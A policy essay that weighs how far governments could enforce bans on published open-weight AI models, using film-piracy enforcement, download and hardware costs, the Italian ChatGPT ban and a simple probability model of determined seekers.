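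Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to settle the question. Commerce's unannounced June letter to Anthropic would be a poor template for such a system. Bans on government purchases raise fewer constitutional problems, because an agency that refuses to buy a model does not stop anyone else from publishing or downloading it.

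## Estimating how far enforcement against AI weights would have to reach

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks a government could usefully ban a dangerous open-weight model even after its developer has published it. He argued in August 2026 that anyone who wanted the model would have to get it from a hub such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. American law can reach all of these companies. Some people would still break the law, but governments ban guns, child abuse images and copyright infringement even though some people break those laws too.

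Tony Peng, an AI reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, thinks such a US ban would come too late because "once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." He says it would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the file.

MacCarthy is more convincing about ordinary companies, which have customers and lawyers and would not want to depend on an illegal download, while Peng is more convincing about people who intend harm. Dario Amodei similarly argued for Anthropic in July that stopping American businesses from using open models would not prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The Week's *AI* reports that a coalition of 200 smaller technology companies also told the administration that restrictions would weaken American start-ups without stopping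 the models from spreading.

The two disagree about whether a bad actor needs an American hub or cloud company, and MacCarthy overstates the case. LLaMA and Mixtral 8x7B both spread over BitTorrent. Businesses also use peer-to-peer software for ordinary model downloads, so an internet provider could not assume that peer-to-peer traffic involved wrongdoing. *P2P-Accelerated AI Model Downloads* (Madduri 2026) describes a system for companies that would otherwise have 200 servers each fetching the same 130-gigabyte model from a hub.

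MacCarthy accepts that US law cannot easily reach foreign hosts and customers, and hopes cooperation with China will fill the gap. On the other side, Stout (2026) calls weights "infinitely replicable" in *Open Models, Closed Minds* but accepts that governments can regulate the companies that provide access to them. Both therefore think enforcement can reach companies. Whether that is enough depends on the government's goal and on several differences between models and films.

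### File size and hardware

Kimi K3, the Chinese model that alarmed American officials in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a format that uses 4 bits for each weight. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the file size is about

2.8 trillion × 4 / 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, the download takes

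1.4 trillion × 8 / 100 million = 112,000 seconds, or about 31 hours

A 2-gigabyte film takes under 3 minutes to download. The real K3 files are slightly larger than calculated here, according to Featherless, which sells access to the model. The table also shows the smallest compressed copy that Featherless lists, and download times for a much faster connection that a data centre might have.

| File | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 gigabits a second |
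|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 2 GB | Under 3 minutes | Under 2 seconds |
| Smallest compressed K3 | 466 GB | 10 hours | 6 minutes |
| K3 at exactly 4 bits per parameter | 1.4 TB | 31 hours | 19 minutes |
| K3 as published | 1.56 TB | 35 hours | 21 minutes |

Peng's figure of "minutes" is therefore realistic for someone with a server in a data centre, but not for most homes. The size of the weights helps enforcers discourage casual copying, but makes little difference to a well-equipped group.

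Hardware is a bigger obstacle. A pirated film plays on any phone. Featherless estimates that running K3 with little loss of quality takes 16 specialised Nvidia chips, which cost about $740,000 to buy or $35,000 to $50,000 a month to rent. Featherless has a commercial reason to make self-hosting look expensive, but other companies also use or recommend costly equipment. NVIDIA (2026) tested the model on eight of its newer chips, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving it efficiently.

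The monthly rental assumes that the chips run continuously. Renting 16 chips for a week would cost about $8,000 to $11,500 at the hourly prices Featherless gives, which a criminal group could afford. Renters can also go outside the three large cloud companies to Vast.ai, a smaller service whose guide *Kimi K3* offers suitable chips on demand. A user could also run the model from a server's ordinary memory, but so slowly that Featherless considers this useful only for jobs left overnight.

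People who need rented chips to run a model depend on cloud companies, so a government could enforce a ban through those companies. Film studios never had a similar option, since nobody needs a company's permission to use a screen. But to enforce a ban on particular models, a cloud company would have to find out what its customers were running, and many customers pay for private servers so that other people can't see what they do.

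This obstacle also applies only to very large models. Most of the celebrity deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues studied are small add-on files for an existing image generator. They are closer to films than to K3 in how easily people can store and share them.

### Using a model without downloading it

Most people who use a model as large as K3 will do so through a company that runs it. Featherless offers it on a $50-a-month plan, and NVIDIA offers a trial version. Fortune (2026) reports that the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform for accessing many companies' models, were all Chinese in one week of June 2026.

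An American host would have to obey an order to stop offering a model, which makes enforcement easier. But a foreign host could keep serving Americans, as foreign streaming sites do. The government would then need internet providers to block the host or payment firms to cut off its income.

Italy provides some evidence of how people react when they lose access to a hosted model. On 1 April 2023 its data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used GitHub records to compare software developers in Italy with those in Austria and France. On the first two business days after the ban, Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as usual to release a version of their software. The difference then disappeared. Searches for VPNs rose, as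 did use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are.

The 50% reduction was from a small base. On a typical day, 2.4% of these developers released anything, and the ban reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity on GitHub did not clearly change, and developers without a listed organisation showed no effect. A later study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week.

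It is also unclear whether the developers recovered by getting around the ban, as Kreitmeir and Raschky believe, or by using another tool. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, remained available. Either way, a ban on one hosted product inconvenienced professionals for a few days at most.

Evidence from other countries on whether bans reduce use is weak. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) estimated how often scientists used ChatGPT in their papers. In one analysis of about 15,300 observations, use was 2.2 percentage points higher in countries without legal access. In a cleaned sample of about 2,200, it was 2.1 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. These results don't show that prohibition increased use, or give any sign that it greatly reduced it.

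### Liability and lawful substitutes

Businesses are much easier to deter than households. A company that builds a product on a banned model risks fines, lost contracts and difficult questions from investors, and any employee could report it. The government might not need a ban. Stout discusses a prediction by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, that officials may instead create "regulatory risk" around Chinese models. A cautious company might then avoid them because it is unsure exactly what the law prohibits.

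That would also affect a lot of lawful activity. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. The respondents came from Y Combinator's network, so the share among all American businesses is probably lower.

Most of these companies could switch to another model, at a higher price or with some loss of quality. Piracy studies suggest that blocking works better when there are good legal alternatives, and a company that wants a coding assistant has more of them than someone who wants to watch a particular football match. Someone planning a cyberattack has fewer alternatives than the company, because the leading closed models are designed to refuse such requests and their developers can close the user's account. Legal alternatives would therefore make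 a ban more effective mainly among the users who pose the least risk.

### Altered copies

People repackage and compress weights for ordinary reasons. Featherless lists five such versions of K3, ranging from an exact equivalent of the original to one less than a third of its size. Each has its own hash, so a hub that blocked only the original's would miss all five.

Fingerprinting like that used for films might recognise a compressed model, because its weights still resemble the original's. But distillation can reproduce some of a model's abilities in a new model that shares none of its weights. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe, both of which would be common.

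Altered copies make every kind of enforcement harder, but they hinder a ban on business use the least, because a regulator can ask a company where its model came from and punish a false answer. A hub with millions of anonymous uploads has much less information about where each model came from.

### How soon a model becomes outdated

An AI model's commercial value falls within months as better models appear, whereas a pirated football stream loses its value within hours and a popular film keeps some for decades. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK AI Security Institute's finding that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. In an evaluation covering more than cyber skills, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro about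 eight months behind the leading models.

If a ban keeps businesses away from a model for a year, they may no longer want it by the time anyone finds a way around the ban. But the government would have to keep adding new models to the ban. In September 2026, Anthropic tested how often models could take control of a program by exploiting a flaw in it. According to Willison (2026), the open model GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of attempts, close to the 6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, had never succeeded. A ban that named only GLM-5.2 would not have covered GLM-5.3, so a law would need to cover models by what they can do rather than by name.

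Models also don't become less capable with age. One that can help someone write an attack program today can still do so in five years, although software companies may by then have fixed the flaws that program exploits. The Decoder quotes the UK institute's warning that open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The risk may be worse in biology than in software. Amodei argues that a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a defence takes years.

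### One hundred people looking for a copy

The piracy studies mostly measure averages, such as the fall in visits per person, and these are little help in estimating the chance that at least one person gets a copy.

Suppose that a set of blocks stops each determined seeker with probability *s*, and that *n* people try independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − sⁿ

If blocks stop each seeker with 90% probability, independently of the others, and 100 people try, the chance that at least one gets the weights is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. With 5 seekers it is 41%. The table shows how quickly the required blocking rate rises with the number of seekers.

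| Share of seekers stopped | Chance that at least one of 5 succeeds | Chance that at least one of 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 5% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | Just under 10% |

If 100 people try to get a model's weights, blocking must have about a 99.9% chance of stopping each of them to keep the chance that at least one succeeds below 10%. After the largest British site block studied, visits to the targeted sites fell by 88%, but that figure does not measure whether any particular person could still find a film.

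The calculation assumes that each person's chance of success is independent of the others', which won't be exactly true. If all 100 people depended on the same hidden source, and either everyone found it or nobody did, the chance of at least one success would be only 10%. Determined people are more likely to try different routes, which brings the chance closer to the figure in the table.

Sharing makes a block much less effective. If nobody shares, a 90% block leaves 10 of the 100 seekers with a copy on average. If the first person to get a copy shares it with everyone else, all 100 will almost always end up with one. The first copy may also date from before the ban, and then blocking downloads helps only if it stops people from finding that copy.

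Getting the file is only the first step, however. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only one in 20 of those who obtained a very large model could also get the chips and had the skill to do serious harm with it. Each seeker's chance would fall from 10% to 0.5%, and the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeded would fall to

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

That is still far too high for a catastrophe, but it shows that controls on chips could achieve something download blocks can't. Sharing would not undo this as easily, since chips can't be copied.

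### Keeping businesses from using a model

This aim requires the least enforcement. A government could prohibit companies from using the model in their products, order American hosts to stop offering it, and require companies to record which models they use. It would not need to block websites or monitor anyone's internet connection.

The piracy studies followed households, so they provide little direct evidence about businesses. The closest result is that larger rounds of site blocking in Britain moved some people to legal services when good ones were available. Businesses have even more reason to switch, because they face real penalties and are easy to identify. The conclusion that such a ban would mostly work is fairly strong, but it is based mainly on how companies respond to other laws.

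There would be gaps, since a company could quietly run a renamed model on its own computers. The law would also need a sound legal basis. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use for many sanctions, exempts informational materials. Stout notes that courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout thinks restrictions on services and transactions, which are the ones this aim needs, have the best chance of surviving in court.

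Just Security describes a less drastic version in which any model, American or Chinese, could enter the US market if it passed safety tests. Once the weights were public, the government could test a foreign model without the developer's help. CAISI has already evaluated Kimi K3, although its preliminary estimate of the model's cyber ability came from a single set of 41 tasks.

The burden of such a ban may limit it more than evasion does. Anthropic complied with the Commerce Department's June 2026 restrictions on its hosted models, and the department lifted them after nearly three weeks, once the company had agreed to extra safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the restrictions were difficult to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. The government may instead have lifted them because it had obtained the safeguards it wanted.

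### Reducing casual downloads

To discourage casual users, a government would first order American hubs to remove the files and keep them out of search results. Madduri calls Hugging Face and the Chinese service ModelScope the world's two largest hubs, so removing a model from Hugging Face alone could affect many users. But Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page links to ModelScope. If ModelScope kept the files, the government would have to ask internet providers to block the site or accept that some downloads would move there.

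The British results suggest that removing a model from one hub would achieve little, but closing most familiar sources could achieve more. Someone who can't find a file in the usual place may give up, especially if the download takes 31 hours. For very large models, orders to the hosts that run them for users would probably reduce casual use more than orders to hubs, since few casual users can run the weights themselves.

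Blocking a whole hub would restrict far more lawful material than blocking a typical pirate site, because both large hubs contain many lawful models and a DNS block can't separate one model from the rest. China has blocked Hugging Face as a whole. Semafor's *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China* reports that the site had been completely unavailable there since at least 12 September 2023. According to ChinaTalk's *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*, a Beijing engineer's post about the block received 1,000 upvotes on a Chinese question-and-answer site before the post disappeared.

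Chinese developers had other sources of models. MindNLP's *Use mirror to download models and datasets*, a guide to one programming toolkit, lists a Hugging Face mirror and several Chinese hubs, though it warns that none has every model. China has since produced many of the leading open models, so the block did not cut its developers off from the technology. The government may only have wanted them to use services it could supervise, and the block may have achieved that.

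Models that users move from one hub to another can also remain available there. The deepfake models that users moved from Civitai to Hugging Face were still easy to find in December 2025, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found more than 29,000 models on the two hubs by searching for terms associated with sexual deepfakes. The search terms included words such as "realistic", so the total probably includes unrelated models.

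Civitai's ban was a weak test of legal enforcement. Neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing these tools, according to Transformer, and no order required Hugging Face to remove them. The files were also small enough for hobbyists to archive thousands of them. A legal order covering a terabyte-sized model could be more effective.

The piracy evidence is therefore moderately strong support for expecting broad action to reduce casual downloads, but weak support for any estimate of how much. The reduction would also be hard to measure. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, notes that people can run open models on any suitable computer, so no central source records how widely they have spread. If a government counted downloads only at the hubs it had ordered to act, it would miss downloads elsewhere, which is also the problem with judging a site block by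 visits to the blocked site.

### Denying a model to determined groups

If 100 terrorist groups tried to obtain a model, a government would have to stop about 99.9% of them, which in practice means all 100. Anti-piracy measures have never come close to that rate, and The Pirate Bay still has millions of visitors.

Once the weights are public, no realistic set of orders is likely to contain them. The government would have to remove the files from hubs everywhere, block foreign sources, prevent peer-to-peer sharing and act against people who already had copies. Even a ban on possession would work only if investigators could find files on private drives around the world. The piracy record strongly supports this conclusion, because ordinary viewers with little at stake have gotten around much simpler blocks.

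One of two better places to act is before publication. Very few companies can train a model as capable as K3, so a government could test each such model and stop dangerous releases. Testing would have to apply abroad too, and Amodei says that to be effective it would need even the Chinese Communist Party "to be on board". Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, think China is moving in that direction. Under the approach they describe, developers could freely release basic capabilities, frontier capabilities would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. China would make those decisions to suit its own security, which may not match what other countries want.

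If open models reach a dangerous ability four to seven months after closed ones, governments can see the danger coming and have some time to test new releases and fix vulnerable software. But a few months is a short time to negotiate an international agreement.

The other place to enforce restrictions is the supply of chips. Cloud companies could check the identity of customers who rent large numbers of them, and export controls could limit who buys them. Film piracy offers no evidence on whether this would work, because watching a film needs no scarce equipment. Just Security accepts that export controls can gain time but doubts that they can succeed when open weights and modified models spread worldwide. Chip controls would also do little to restrict small models that run on one computer.

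### Would the slope be steeper for AI?

Volokh describes a slippery slope in which a widely ignored law creates pressure for stricter enforcement. A ban on business use would create little of this pressure, because most companies would obey it. An attempt to deny a published model to everyone could create a lot of it, because the attempt would fail by its own standard as soon as one dangerous group got a copy, and each remaining way to get one would seem to justify another enforcement power.

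Just Security warned in an earlier article that export controls on open models would require developers to check their users' identities, "destroying the core of open access". If people then got the weights from someone who had passed the check, officials might next propose blocks on foreign hubs and monitoring by cloud companies. These proposals would be harder to resist than similar ones for films, because voters who don't mind a pirated match may still worry about a very small chance of a biological weapon.

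Other differences would slow the escalation of enforcement. Many large technology companies have already objected to limits on open models, whereas few opposed stronger anti-piracy enforcement except during the SOPA protest. Most businesses will also lose interest in a banned model once a better lawful one appears. And because nobody can fully measure how far a model has spread, a failing rule might attract little attention for years.

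Anti-piracy law grew over a quarter of a century, in response to losses that accumulated slowly and were open to dispute. A serious attack using a banned open model could lead to several new powers at once, before anyone had worked out whether the attackers got the weights from a hub, a foreign host or a copy made before the ban. A law aimed only at businesses would therefore probably lead to further powers less readily than anti-piracy law did, while a law meant to keep a published model out of everyone's hands would probably lead to them more readily.
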